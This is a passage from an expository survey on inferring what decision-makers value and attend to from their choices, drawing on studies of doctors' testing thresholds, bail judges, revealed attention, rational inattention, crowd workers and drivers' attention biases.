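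A doctor's threshold also shows how she weighs one kind of error against the other. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, analyse this using inverse decision theory, an existing framework for inferring from yes-or-no decisions how bad someone considers one error relative to the other. In their main example, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be how bad she considers treating someone who isn't having one, and 1 − c how bad she considers failing to treat someone who is. As before, only the ratio matters, so we can choose units in which the two add up to 1. If the probability of a heart attack is q, treating and not treating are equally bad on average when (1 − q) × c = q × (1 − c), which simplifies to q = c. She should therefore treat whenever q is at least c. A doctor with a threshold of 10% acts as if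 a missed heart attack were nine times as bad as a needless treatment. By the same arithmetic, Ellis acts as if a missed clot were between 5.7 and 11.5 times as bad as a needless test, and Grant acts as if it were at least 32 times as bad.

We can't learn anything about c from easy cases. For example, nobody would quarantine a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test for a dangerous disease, however much they cared about public health. But people might disagree about a traveller with some symptoms and no test result, and their decisions would show how they weigh public health against freedom of movement.

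Laidlaw and Russell also work out how many decisions an analyst needs to see. To estimate c to within ε, with a probability of at most δ of missing by more, it is enough to observe

ln(2/δ) / (p × ε)

decisions, where p measures how common cases are near the threshold. If risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then p = 1, and 185 decisions are enough to estimate c to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, the analyst needs 1,845. If every case is clear-cut, no number is enough. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no other method could do much better.

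They then let the doctor be suboptimal by ignoring some of the information she has. Suppose her threshold is 10% and she looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, not at the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. She treats two patients who look the same to her and have an average risk of 12%, although their ECGs would show risks of 2% and 22%. She doesn't treat another such pair, whose average risk is 8%, although their ECGs would show risks of 1% and 15%. If the analyst assumed that she used all the information, he would see her treat someone at 2% and send home someone at 15%, which fits no threshold. If he knows what she ignores, he can use the averages instead and place her threshold between 8% and 12%.

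If the analyst doesn't know what information the doctor ignores, he has to infer that along with her threshold. Laidlaw and Russell show that this is possible under an extra technical condition, but it takes more data. Halving the margin of error can require four times as many decisions instead of twice as many. Assuming only that the doctor is close to optimal isn't enough, because then even unlimited data may not determine c. So the analyst still needs a specific theory of how she falls short, as in the earlier methods. Here the theory is that she chooses the best possible cutoff for the information she uses.

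Laidlaw and Russell suggest estimating c separately for different groups of people to check whether a decision-maker treats them equally. For Ford, this would give a c of at most 3% for lung patients and between 8% and 15% for cancer patients. Their method would attribute the difference to how much she minds each error, even if the actual cause was that she underestimated the risk to cancer patients.

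### CT scans for blood clots

Laidlaw and Russell assume that the analyst knows the true risks, though they admit this is rare. Real records usually contain results only for the patients whom doctors chose to test, which is known as the selective labels problem. Doctors test the patients who look sickest to them, so an untested patient is probably healthier than a tested one with an identical record. An analyst who assumed both were equally ill would find mistakes where there were none.

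Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2016), in *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing*, tried to solve this problem by modelling how doctors choose whom to test. They studied CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blockage in a lung artery, usually caused by a blood clot. Their data covered 1.9 million emergency visits between 2000 and 2009 by patients on Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for older people. The roughly 6,600 doctors scanned 3.8% of these patients and found an embolism in 6.9% of those scanned.

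In the model, a doctor orders a scan if she thinks the risk of an embolism is above her own threshold. She estimates the risk from the patient's recorded characteristics, such as age and past illnesses, and from things she sees that are not in the records. She may give the recorded characteristics the wrong weights.

Abaluck and colleagues estimated a doctor's threshold from the patients who got a scan although their records made one unlikely. The doctor must have seen something that only just persuaded her to order the scan, so the share of these patients who had an embolism is roughly her threshold. The calculation also corrects for any wrong weights. Many doctors had no such patients, so Abaluck and colleagues estimated their thresholds from the rest of the model.

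The researchers compared risk factors to find which ones doctors weighed wrongly. If two factors raise a doctor's chance of ordering a scan by the same amount, and she weighs both correctly, they should also raise the share of positive scans by the same amount. If one raises that share more, she is giving that factor too little weight.

The average threshold was 5.6%. A doctor with that threshold acts as if finding an embolism mattered about 17 times as much as avoiding a needless scan. Thresholds varied widely, with a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points. Doctors in the top tenth by scanning rate scanned 8.2% of their patients, compared with 1.7% in the bottom tenth. Doctors who scanned more also tended to find fewer embolisms per scan. If they had scanned more only because their patients were at higher risk, they should have found more per scan.

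Doctors also seemed to misjudge which patients were at risk. They were slightly less likely to scan patients with a history of prostate cancer than other patients, but scans of these patients were over 50% more likely to find an embolism. They were 0.9 percentage points less likely to scan someone who had been in hospital within the past month, and the model implies that they underestimated such patients' risk by 11 points. Doctors gave too much weight to conditions that cause similar symptoms, such as chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They also scanned Black patients less often than others, even though Black patients were at higher risk.

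Abaluck and colleagues estimated the harm from these errors using outside figures for the costs and benefits of scanning. On those figures, 84% of doctors scanned too readily. Stopping this would raise the net benefit of scanning by 60%, while weighing the recorded risk factors correctly would raise it by more than 300%. Doctors' misjudgements therefore appeared to do more harm than their low thresholds for scanning.

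The evidence of misjudgement depends on the assumption that the information doctors see but the records lack varies in the same way for every kind of patient. This assumption is false for Grant's patients, because mild symptoms are twice as common among those with lung disease. So although she makes no mistake, she tests fewer of her cancer patients and finds more clots per test among them, as real doctors did with prostate cancer patients. Similarly, people who have recently left hospital may often come back for reasons unrelated to their lungs. Doctors would then be right to scan few of them, even if the scans they did order found many embolisms. Abaluck and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Their main results held when they let the unrecorded information vary more for some doctors than for others, but they didn't have enough data to let it vary freely between kinds of patients.

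The model also cannot distinguish a doctor who overestimates everyone's risk from one with a lower threshold, as Abaluck and colleagues note. Outcomes can show that a doctor ranks her patients wrongly by risk, but if she ranks them correctly, they show only her effective threshold.

### Tests for heart attack

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, looked at what happened to untested patients rather than estimating what tests would have found. Their main data came from 246,265 emergency visits to a large American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors tested for a blocked heart artery in 2.9% of visits, using either a stress test (with exercise or a drug) or an invasive procedure called catheterisation. Of the tested patients, 14.6% then had a stent or bypass surgery, which Mullainathan and Obermeyer counted as a positive result.

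Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained an algorithm to predict these results from 16,405 pieces of information about each patient. Its predictions for untested patients were not credible. In the data set aside for checking, doctors had found 266 positive cases, and the algorithm implied that testing the high-risk patients they had left untested would find another 2,738. Adding ECGs to the algorithm, for patients who had them, lowered the predicted risk for all of the highest-risk untested patients, so doctors had evidently been making good use of the ECGs.

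Mullainathan and Obermeyer used the algorithm only to pick out groups of patients in which doctors might be making mistakes. Even a poor algorithm can do this, because the evidence of a mistake comes from the patients' outcomes. Of the untested patients in the highest of ten risk bands, 15.6% had serious heart problems or died within 30 days, compared with 1.1% of all untested patients. This band contained 0.15% of all untested patients. Common clinical guidelines recommend considering a test when the risk exceeds 2%.

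Doctors also tested many patients who were unlikely to benefit. Testing looks like good value on average, at about $90,000 for each year of life saved, but the figure was about $1.35 million in the fifth of tests with the lowest predicted risk.

Doctors may have a low threshold for testing because they are paid for each test or fear missing a heart attack. That could explain the excess tests, but not why the same doctors fail to test people at high risk. Mullainathan and Obermeyer argue that the two patterns together suggest doctors misjudge risk.

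Doctors may have recognised that some untested patients were at high risk but judged them too frail for a stent or surgery. In that case, they should still have ordered an ECG, which is cheap and harmless and helps guide other treatment. Among the highest-risk untested patients who didn't get an ECG, 4.3% had a serious heart problem or died within 30 days. This suggests that doctors had overlooked the danger.

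Stronger evidence comes from comparing staff shifts, some of which tested more than others even though their patients were much alike. Overall, death rates were not detectably different on shifts that tested more. But patients in the highest-risk fifth were about a third less likely to die within a year if they arrived during the highest-testing shifts rather than the lowest-testing ones. Unrecorded frailty can't easily explain that difference, unless frailer patients happened to arrive when the staff tested less. The comparison doesn't show that every high-risk patient would benefit from a test, because some wouldn't get one on any shift.

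Mullainathan and Obermeyer also looked at what caused doctors' errors. Among patients with the same predicted risk, those who complained of chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to get a test. Doctors gave too much weight to symptoms, especially those typical of a heart attack. Typical symptoms, such as chest pain and shortness of breath, are much more common in people who have a heart attack than in people who don't. Once Mullainathan and Obermeyer accounted for these, other symptoms, such as dizziness and nausea, had little further effect. Doctors also gave too little weight to past laboratory results and vital signs.

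Doctors also seemed to base their decisions on too few facts. The model that best predicted whom they would test used 49 pieces of information, but predicting the test results took 224. Doctors weighed most of the 49 fairly well, so their mistakes may have come largely from the information they left out.

This part of the analysis is less secure than the evidence from outcomes, because it compares doctors with the algorithm's predictions. A doctor may see that a patient with chest pain looks pale or sweaty, information the algorithm doesn't have. Mullainathan and Obermeyer checked that risk scores based only on symptoms, or only on typical symptoms, added nothing to the algorithm's ability to predict tested patients' results, but they still describe these findings as suggestive.

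The cause of the excess tests affects what a hospital should do about them. If low thresholds were the only problem, rewarding doctors for testing less would mostly remove wasteful tests. But doctors on the shifts with the least testing also did fewer useful tests. They tested 5.8% of the highest-risk patients, compared with 32.3% on the shifts with the most testing.

### When no preference fits

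The studies of doctors test whether particular mistakes explain the data. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) instead asks when we can rule out every explanation that doesn't involve a mistake. His example is judges in New York City, who decide whether to release defendants before trial partly by predicting whether they will come back to court. If a judge detains someone, nobody learns whether that person would have come back.

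Rambachan first sets out which preferences count as possible explanations. For example, a judge's aversion to each kind of error might depend on the defendant's race but not on whether the defendant has missed court dates before. Missed dates would then affect her decision only by changing how likely she thinks the defendant is to return to court. She makes a systematic prediction mistake if no preference of this kind, combined with a correct interpretation of the evidence, could explain her choices, whatever additional information she might have had.

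Suppose a strict judge handles 100 defendants who have never missed a court date. She releases 60 of them, and three fail to return. A lenient judge gets 100 similar defendants and releases 95, of whom six fail to return. Even if all five people he detained would also have failed to return, the total would be 11. The strict judge's defendants should therefore include no more than about 11 people who would fail to return if released. She released three of them, so at most about eight of the 40 people she detained, or 20%, would have failed to return.

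Suppose the strict judge also releases some defendants of the same race who have missed court dates before, and 30% of them fail to return. If she judges risks accurately and releases everyone below some threshold, that threshold must be at least 30%, because these defendants' average risk can't exceed it. Everyone she detains must then have a risk of at least 30%. But at most 20% of the detained defendants with no missed court dates would have failed to return, so no threshold fits both facts. This is true even if she learned things in the courtroom that the data lack, because such information could only help her sort defendants into those above and below her threshold.

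The test needs two assumptions. One is that some of the defendants' characteristics affect the judge's predictions but not her preferences. If her threshold could vary with every characteristic, she might just be more willing to take a risk on people with missed court dates. The other is a limit on how many of the detained defendants would have failed to return, since otherwise all of them might have. New York assigns defendants to judges almost at random, so researchers can calculate such limits by comparing judges. Rambachan proves that unless both assumptions are made, any pattern of decisions fits some preference.

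Using records from 2008 to 2013, he estimates that at least 20% of the judges made systematic prediction mistakes. Their decisions responded too little to the difference between predictably low-risk and predictably high-risk defendants. The other judges may have made mistakes too, because the test detects only mistakes that no permitted preference can explain. A judge who overestimated every defendant's risk in the same way would pass, because she would look like a judge with a lower tolerance for risk.

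Rambachan also simulated replacing these judges with an algorithm. The results were at least as good as the judges' when the algorithm made only the decisions where he had found mistakes, which were at the extremes of predicted risk. But when it made all the decisions, the results were worse under some assumptions about how to weigh missed court dates against detention. So finding mistakes in some of the judges' decisions does not justify overruling them in all of them.

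### Aims that the outcome leaves out

All of these methods assume the recorded outcome measures what the agent was trying to achieve. A judge who also wants to prevent violence might detain people she expects to return to court. If the analyst assumes the charge doesn't affect her preferences, he will mistake her concern about violence for a bad prediction. So when a judge fails Rambachan's test, either she made a mistake or the analyst wrongly restricted her preferences. Rambachan repeated the test under several restrictions, which makes the second explanation less likely but can't rule it out.

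Abaluck and colleagues considered the same objection. Doctors seemed to underestimate the risk of embolism in people with Alzheimer's disease, but they may have thought that treating an embolism does less good for someone with a severe, progressive illness. Abaluck and colleagues found no such explanation for most other factors. For example, doctors also scanned younger patients less than their risk warranted, although younger patients have more years of life to gain from treatment.

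In the heart attack study, Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that more experienced doctors tested less on average, but matched their tests better to predicted risk. With each additional year of experience, doctors tested 0.58 percentage points more of the highest-risk patients and 0.04 points fewer of the lowest-risk ones. We would expect this if doctors were learning from their mistakes, but it isn't clear why experience would bring their choices closer to the actual risks if less experienced doctors had been pursuing a different aim. However, the study compared different doctors rather than following the same ones over time, so those who judged risks poorly may have been more likely to leave.

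## Inferring what an agent paid attention to

Mullainathan and Obermeyer suspected that doctors misjudged the risk of heart attack largely because they left out information. Agents also leave out options, and an observer who sees only the final choice may not be able to tell an option the agent didn't notice from one it disliked.

Suppose Dr Hart prescribes from a list on a hospital screen and never chooses drug Z. She may think Z is worse than the drugs she chooses, or she may never have scrolled down to it. The hospital could show her trial results in the first case, but moving Z up the list would do more good in the second. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, make the same point about a firm that needs to know whether customers dislike its unpopular product or haven't noticed it.

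An agent's consideration set is the set of options it compares before choosing. Standard revealed preference theory assumes that this set contains every available option. Caplin (2016) objects in *Measuring and Modeling Attention* that ordinary choice data confound what people value with what they perceive.

But an observer who drops the assumption has to replace it with another about what the agent noticed. Otherwise he could say that Hart noticed only the drug she chose each time, and her choices would then fit any ranking of the drugs. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem raised the same difficulty for planners and rewards.

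### What happens when an option disappears

Masatlioglu and colleagues replace the assumption of full attention with a much weaker one. If an agent doesn't notice an option, then removing that option doesn't change what it notices. In symbols, let Γ(S) be the set of options the agent notices when S is available. Then

Γ(S) = Γ(S without x), whenever x is not in Γ(S)

A pattern of attention that meets this condition is called an attention filter. For example, someone who doesn't know that a drug exists won't react when it goes out of stock. The condition also holds for someone who notices only the first page of search results, or only the three cheapest suppliers. It holds too for someone who decides which options are worth inspecting, because any option she could inspect after an ignored one disappears was already available to her. It can fail on a crowded shelf, where removing an overlooked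 product might make another one easier to see.

Suppose Hart chooses drug X when X, Y and Z are all in stock. One day Y runs out, and she chooses Z, although X is still in stock. If she had not noticed Y before, its absence would not have changed her consideration set, and she would have chosen X again. So she must have noticed Y, and since she chose X over it, she prefers X to Y.

How she ranks X against Z remains open, because two explanations fit:

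| Her ranking | What she notices when all three are in stock | What she notices when Y is out of stock |
|---|---|---|
| Z, then X, then Y | X and Y | X and Z |
| X, then Y, then Z | X and Y | Z |

The first would be true if the screen showed only the first two drugs in stock. The second would be true if X and Y belonged to one class of drugs and Z to another, and the screen opened at the class with more drugs in stock, or at Z's class if there was a tie. An observer who assumed that Hart considered every drug in stock would find no ranking that fits Hart's choices, and might conclude that Hart has no stable preferences.

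An eye tracker could settle the matter. If it showed that Hart looked at X on the day she chose Z, she must prefer Z to X. An observer could also assume that she always considers at least two drugs. She would then have considered both X and Z that day, so she must prefer Z, and she must have overlooked it when all three were in stock.

Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that choices reveal a preference in only two ways. Either removing an unchosen option changes the choice, as with Y, or the preference follows from a chain of such cases. This result can overturn a seemingly obvious conclusion. In their example, a shopper ranks four products A, B, C and D in that order, but visits only a supermarket's first aisle, which holds two products. The shop always puts C and D there if it has them. B can't share the aisle with D because both come in big boxes, and A goes there only if there is room left.

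The shopper never buys B while D is on sale, and she buys D when only those two are available. By a cautious rule that the economists Bernheim and Rangel proposed for judging what makes people better off, D is better for her than B. But her other purchases show that she prefers B to D. With all four products on sale, she buys C. When D sells out, she switches to B, so she must have noticed D and preferred C to it. When C sells out as well, she switches to A, so she must have noticed C and preferred B to it.

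A person's choices can also show that the theory is wrong about them. Suppose Hart chose X from one list, and removing Y changed her choice, but she chose Y from another list, and removing X changed her choice. The theory would then imply that she prefers X to Y and also Y to X. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that some ranking and attention filter explain an agent's choices exactly when the choices imply no such contradiction, including longer cycles such as preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

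So only inconsistent choices are informative. If Hart always chose X when it was in stock, Y when X wasn't, and Z only when it was the last one left, she could be ranking the drugs in that order. Or she could have any ranking and notice only the first drug on the list. Masatlioglu and colleagues point out that the classical theory has the same weakness and yields an answer only if we assume full attention.

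Attention may also vary from one occasion to the next. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (Wang, 2026) summarises a model by the economists Manzini and Mariotti in which an agent notices each option with a fixed probability, whatever else is available. Suppose Hart notices drug X for 60% of her patients and drug Z for 50%, independently, and prescribes nothing if she notices neither. When only X is in stock, she prescribes it to 60%. If Z arrives and she prefers X, she still prescribes X to 60%, and prescribes Z to half of the rest, or 20%. If she prefers Z, she prescribes it to 50%, and X falls to 30%. An observer can learn her ranking by checking whether she prescribes X less often once Z arrives, and can then work out how often she notices each drug.

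This result holds only if Hart's chance of noticing X stays at 60% when Z is added to the list. If the longer list made her less likely to notice X, its share would fall even though she preferred it, and the observer would get her ranking backwards.

### Choosing how closely to look

Revealed attention assumes that the agent has a stable ranking, but not that it directs its attention sensibly. Rational inattention, which follows the work of the economist Christopher Sims, makes the stronger assumption that the agent gathers the best amount and kind of information, given the time or mental effort this takes.

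Suppose Hart now reads X-rays for fractures. She knows how common fractures are, and she can glance at an X-ray or study it. Studying it makes her diagnosis more accurate but takes more effort. In the model, she chooses how to look to maximise the expected value of her diagnosis minus the effort of looking, and then makes the best diagnosis she can from what she saw. The observer can't see how closely she looked, whereas in inverse active sensing the observer knows which tests the agent ordered.

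An observer who later learns which patients had fractures can still test this account. *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2015) derives two conditions that an agent's choices meet if and only if some cost of information explains them. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy's test for doctors in different wards has the same two parts.

The first condition, no improving action switches, says that the agent makes the best use of what it learned. Write p(x | a) for the probability that the true state was x, given that the agent chose action a, and u(x, a) for the value of choosing a in state x. Then for every action a that the agent chooses, and every alternative b,

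Σₓ p(x | a) × [u(x, a) − u(x, b)] ≥ 0

Suppose 20 of Hart's 100 patients have fractures. She diagnoses a fracture in 16 of them and in 32 of the 80 patients without one. If she considered both kinds of error equally bad, she would do better to tell all 48 of these patients that they had no fracture, because she would then make 16 errors among them instead of 32. Her choices would therefore fail the test, however closely she looked and however much effort that took.

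Her diagnoses pass the test if she considers a missed fracture at least twice as bad as a false alarm. There is also an upper limit, because four of the 52 patients she cleared had fractures. If she considered a missed fracture more than 12 times as bad as a false alarm, she should have diagnosed fractures in all 52. An observer can therefore conclude that the ratio is between 2 and 12 without knowing anything about what she paid attention to.

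The second condition, no improving attention cycles, says that the agent could not do better overall by moving its attention around between different problems. Let G(i, j) be the value of the information that the agent gathers in problem i, if the agent uses it as well as possible in problem j. For two problems, the condition is

G(1, 1) + G(2, 2) ≥ G(1, 2) + G(2, 1)

and similar inequalities apply to longer cycles of problems. Suppose half of the patients in both the clinic and the emergency department have fractures, and that a correct diagnosis is worth 10 in the clinic and 20 in the emergency department. A wrong one is worth nothing. Hart's colleague Dr Ingram works in both places too.

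| Doctor | Accuracy in the clinic | Accuracy in the emergency department | Total value | Total value if she swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hart | 70% | 80% | 7 + 16 = 23 | 8 + 14 = 22 |
| Ingram | 80% | 70% | 8 + 14 = 22 | 7 + 16 = 23 |

If Ingram swapped the ways she looks at emergency and clinic X-rays, she would gain 1 unit for the same total effort, however much effort each way takes. So the effort of getting information can't explain why she doesn't swap them.

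Hart passes, and the observer can use her choices to estimate roughly how much effort the extra care takes, measured in the same units as her gains. Raising her accuracy from 70% to 80% in the clinic would gain her 1 unit, but she doesn't do it, so the effort must be at least 1. In the emergency department the same improvement gains her 2 units and she makes it, so the effort is at most 2. The observer can only work this out by knowing what correct diagnoses are worth to her. As in inverse active sensing, only the ratio of that value to the effort affects what she does, so the observer can't tell from her accuracy alone whether she cares little about fractures or finds X-rays hard to read.

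Wang describes laboratory experiments by Dean and Neligh in which people's choices broadly fitted a model of this kind that assumes no particular formula for the cost.

### The cost of information as a formula

To get more than ranges, analysts usually assume a formula for the cost. The most common choice is Shannon mutual information, which measures how much the agent's uncertainty falls on average, multiplied by a price λ. The agent's choices then follow a version of the noisy-optimality formula:

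P(action, given the state) ∝ P₀(action) × exp(value of the action in that state / λ)

Here P₀ is how often the agent chooses the action overall. The errors look like those of noisy optimality with ρ = 1/λ, but they come from the agent's decision not to gather more information rather than from mistakes in acting. P₀ depends on what the agent believed before looking and on how much effort it takes to get information, so a change in either can change the agent's choices even if its values stay the same.

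P₀ can be zero for some options, so rational inattention can also explain consideration sets. By this formula, Hart's accuracy of 70% in the clinic implies a λ of about 11.8. If fewer than 30% of her patients there had fractures, looking would no longer be worth the effort, and she would clear everyone without looking. An observer who saw her miss every fracture might think she didn't care about them, although a correct diagnosis would be worth as much to her as before.

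The formula also makes a prediction that the two general conditions don't. If Hart is 70% accurate when a correct diagnosis is worth 10, she should be 84.5% accurate when it is worth 20, but she is only 80% accurate. Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto (2026), in *Modeling information acquisition*, note that real people in perceptual experiments also often respond less to incentives than the Shannon cost predicts, and propose a wider family of costs that allows for this.

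Suppose an analyst knows Hart's accuracies but not how much she values a correct diagnosis. If he used the Shannon formula, with the same λ in both places, he would conclude that she values a correct diagnosis about 1.6 times as much in the emergency department as in the clinic, when the true ratio is 2. Data from more patients would not correct this, because the error comes from the formula.

Another weakness of the Shannon cost, according to Bloedel and colleagues, is that it distinguishes states only by their payoffs. It should be harder to tell a hairline fracture from a healthy bone than to tell a clean break from one, but the Shannon cost treats the two tasks alike if the payoffs are the same. An analyst who used it might therefore conclude that a doctor who missed a hairline fracture cared little about finding it, when the X-ray was simply hard to read.

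### Comments on YouTube

*Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior* (Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak, 2019) applied Caplin and Dean's conditions outside the laboratory. The data covered about 140,000 videos from 25,000 channels between 2007 and 2015. The paper treated each group of users as a single agent. The state was whether a video had more than 10,000 views after one day. The action had six possible values, which combined the number of comments after two days (fewer than 100, or more) with the balance of likes and dislikes (more likes, more dislikes, or about the same number of each).

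Unlike in the X-ray example, Hoiles and colleagues didn't know what the agents valued, so they searched for any utility function that satisfied both conditions, and allowed a different one for each type of video. They first used a neural network to sort the videos into four groups by title and thumbnail image, and compared gaming videos with the rest in each group. All four groups passed. They then compared YouTube's 18 categories two at a time, and 45 of the 153 pairs passed. These were all the possible pairs among ten of the categories, which contained 90% of the videos.

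When Hoiles and colleagues required the cost to have the Shannon form, only two categories passed, and at most three passed under a more flexible formula. So if these users were choosing their attention optimally, their costs mostly didn't follow the formula that analysts most often assume.

A pass is hard to interpret because, as in the most general version of Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy's test, a utility function that gives every outcome the same value satisfies all of the inequalities. More than a hundred pairs failed, so the calculation must have excluded this solution, and the results depend on how it did so. Hoiles and colleagues also conclude that commenting in every category was approximately rational, because the pairs that failed did so by small margins. But a utility function that barely distinguishes between the six actions would break the inequalities only slightly, whatever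 the users did.

Hoiles and colleagues also conclude that users prefer to comment on popular videos, because the utilities they recovered were higher for videos with many views, but the test can't support this. If we added 5 to the utility of all six actions whenever a video had many views, the differences between actions would stay the same. Both sides of every comparison between ways of paying attention would also rise by the same amount, so the same groups would pass. The utilities can show how a group prefers to react to a given kind of video, but not whether it prefers one kind of video to the other.

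The model also assumes that these users must make an effort to find out how popular a video is. There is some doubt about this, because Hoiles and colleagues note that the view count is among the first things users see. They report that the recovered utilities predict commenting with 83% accuracy, which may help a company forecast comments but doesn't establish what the users value.

### Separating taste from the cost of information

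In most real data, the observer doesn't know which choice was right for each person. A worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for short tasks, might turn down $4 to transcribe a five-minute interview because she dislikes transcription. She might also turn it down because she doesn't know how hard she would find this recording and doesn't think finding out is worth the effort. Wang studies when an observer can tell how much each reason contributes across many workers and tasks.

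Wang's method needs two things to vary. The first, such as the pay, must change what the task is worth to the worker. The second, such as how clearly the advertisement describes the task, must change how costly it is to learn about the task without changing the part of its value that she already knows. For each level of clarity, the observer records what share of workers accept at each rate of pay, which gives a distribution of the lowest pay that workers act as if they would accept. Wang assumes that workers' tastes are the same for clear and unclear advertisements, so the way this distribution changes with clarity reveals the cost of information. The observer can then subtract the effect of that cost to recover the distribution of tastes, without assuming its shape.

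Wang applied a version of this to existing Mechanical Turk data and found that information costs were lowest, and close to zero, when the advertisement specified both what workers had to do and how much of it. The estimated model then gave these results for other costs:

| | Share of workers who take a task | Rise in that share for each 1% rise in pay |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated information costs | 2.62% | 0.287% |
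| Half those costs | 8.90% | 0.068% |
| No information costs | 12.87% | 0.037% |

An observer who assumed that workers already knew all about the tasks would infer from the 2.62% that they dislike the work much more than they do, and would also overestimate how much they care about pay. However, the second and third rows are simulations rather than observations of workers.

The crucial assumption is that tastes are independent of how clear the advertisement is. Employers who write clear advertisements may also offer tasks that are more pleasant or suit more people. If so, the method would count part of the workers' liking for those tasks as an effect of easier access to information. Wang also assumes the Shannon cost, and that workers know how tastes are distributed in general before they learn about their own. A worker who wrongly expects most transcription to be miserable might not look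 into the task, and the model would attribute this to her tastes or to how hard it is for her to get information.

Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, study agents whose initial beliefs may be wrong and are unknown to the observer. They also use the Shannon cost, but their argument doesn't need some agents to have information costs close to zero, which they say Wang's does. They divide payoffs, information costs and initial beliefs each into a part that depends on things the observer can see and a part that varies between people for reasons the observer can't see.

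If people differ only in ways the observer can see, and the things he can see vary enough, he can recover even their initial beliefs, meaning what they believed before they looked, from their choices. If people also differ in hidden ways, he can still recover how payoffs and costs depend on the things he sees, but to recover initial beliefs in full he has to assume that they are not too far from the truth.

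This result is more helpful than the earlier ones to an observer of Dr Cole, who overrates her test, because enough variation of the right kind can separate what an agent values from what it wrongly believes. But it assumes that the agent responds optimally to its beliefs and costs, and that the costs follow a particular formula. Evidence from experiments and from YouTube gives reason to doubt that formula.

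### Planning with a simplified picture

Drivers can't keep track of everything around them. An overtaking driver has to think about the car ahead and the car in the next lane, but can safely ignore one parked on the verge. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) try to infer from a driver's movements which kinds of object she tends to notice or ignore.

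Their model of the driver builds on a psychological theory called value-guided construal. A construal is a simplified picture of the situation that contains only some of its objects. The driver plans the best route based on this picture and then follows it in the real world, where the objects she left out can still hit her. A picture's value is how well she would do by planning with it, minus 1 for each object it contains, so including an object is worthwhile only if it improves her result by more than 1.

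Banerjee and colleagues add biases, which make some kinds of object more or less likely to enter the picture, however much they matter. Someone who learned to drive in North Dakota may look out for ice by habit, while someone from southern California may not. The probability of each picture follows the noisy-optimality formula:

P(picture) ∝ exp(value of the picture + bias towards the objects in it)

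Suppose the road has one patch of ice. Knowing about it is worth 3 to the driver, because she can avoid a skid, but the effort of keeping it in mind subtracts 1. Without bias, she notices the ice with probability e² / (e² + 1), or 88%. With a bias of −3 against noticing ice, the probability falls to 27%.

The observer sees only her route, so he has to consider every picture she might have had:

P(route, given the biases) = Σ P(picture, given the biases) × P(route, given the picture)

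where the sum runs over all possible pictures. Suppose a driver who has noticed the ice crosses it 5% of the time, and one who hasn't crosses it 90% of the time. The unbiased driver then crosses it with probability 0.88 × 0.05 + 0.12 × 0.90, or about 15%. For the biased driver, the figure is 67%. Seeing a driver cross the ice once therefore makes the bias more than four times as likely, relative to no bias, as it was before. Banerjee and colleagues look for the biases that make all of the observed routes most probable.

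They first tested the method in a small grid world with parked cars, traffic cones and ice. A simulated driver gained 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ended the trip, and lost 10 for hitting a cone. Ice carried no penalty but made the car slip sideways 40% of the time. They simulated 1,000 drivers with random biases about the three kinds of object and collected 125 routes from each.

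The method recovered the biases about ice and cones well, but did much worse for parked cars. Hitting a parked car is so bad that drivers tended to notice parked cars even when they were biased against noticing them, so the bias had less effect on their routes. This is a drawback for safety uses, because biases about the things that matter most will often be the hardest to measure. A more dangerous setting doesn't necessarily help, since it gives the driver more reason to overcome the bias.

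### Where standard inverse reinforcement learning goes wrong

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the driver sees everything, so it has to explain her route by what she wants. If she drives over ice, it may infer that she likes ice. Banerjee and colleagues tested whether such an explanation could at least reproduce the behaviour.

In one simulation, a driver with a moderate bias against noticing ice made 100 trips on a road with two patches of ice between traffic cones. The standard method started with the true rewards and could add a bonus for driving on ice between cones. It could also adjust how noisy the driver's choices were, how often she acted at random and how much she discounted the future.

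The real driver crossed the two patches about equally often. The driver inferred by the standard method mostly crossed the first and avoided the second. It also moved more erratically and sometimes failed to reach the goal. This makes sense, because someone who enjoys driving on ice still knows she may slip and plans her route accordingly, while a driver who hasn't noticed the ice drives across it as if it were ordinary road.

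The analyst would wrongly report that the driver likes ice, and he would also predict the wrong route. When that prediction failed, he could realise that his report might be wrong too. Cole's observer had no such clue, because Cole's choices fitted his model perfectly.

Banerjee and colleagues chose this road to show that the standard method can fail, so we can't infer from it how often the method fails. They also allowed only a few kinds of bonus in the reward function. A reward function that valued each square of the grid separately might have fitted the routes better, though it would have described what the driver wanted even less accurately.

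### Simulated drivers on real roads

Summing over every possible picture is practical in a small grid, but with 15 vehicles on the road there are more than 32,000 possible pictures. Banerjee and colleagues simplified this by assuming that the driver attends to only one other vehicle, which leaves 15. To avoid planning afresh for each picture, they took a neural network already trained to drive in a simulator and hid from it every vehicle that wasn't in the picture.

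From a public collection of real traffic recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company, they chose ten scenes in which the driver had to merge, change lanes or give way. In one motorway scene, the network drove almost as well with only the vehicle ahead in its input as with all the vehicles. With only a vehicle behind in its input, it drove into the one ahead.

The biases in this experiment concerned how other vehicles were moving relative to the driver's own, such as their direction. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 215 drivers with different biases and reliably recovered the biases from 80 short trips per driver, or about 12 minutes of driving. The method needed at least that much data per driver to produce a stable estimate.

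The roads and the other vehicles' movements were real, but the neural network did all the driving from which biases were inferred. Each simulated driver also kept the same picture of its surroundings for a whole trip. A human driver would update hers when a child stepped into the road, and a method that didn't allow for this might misclassify a late reaction as a lasting bias.

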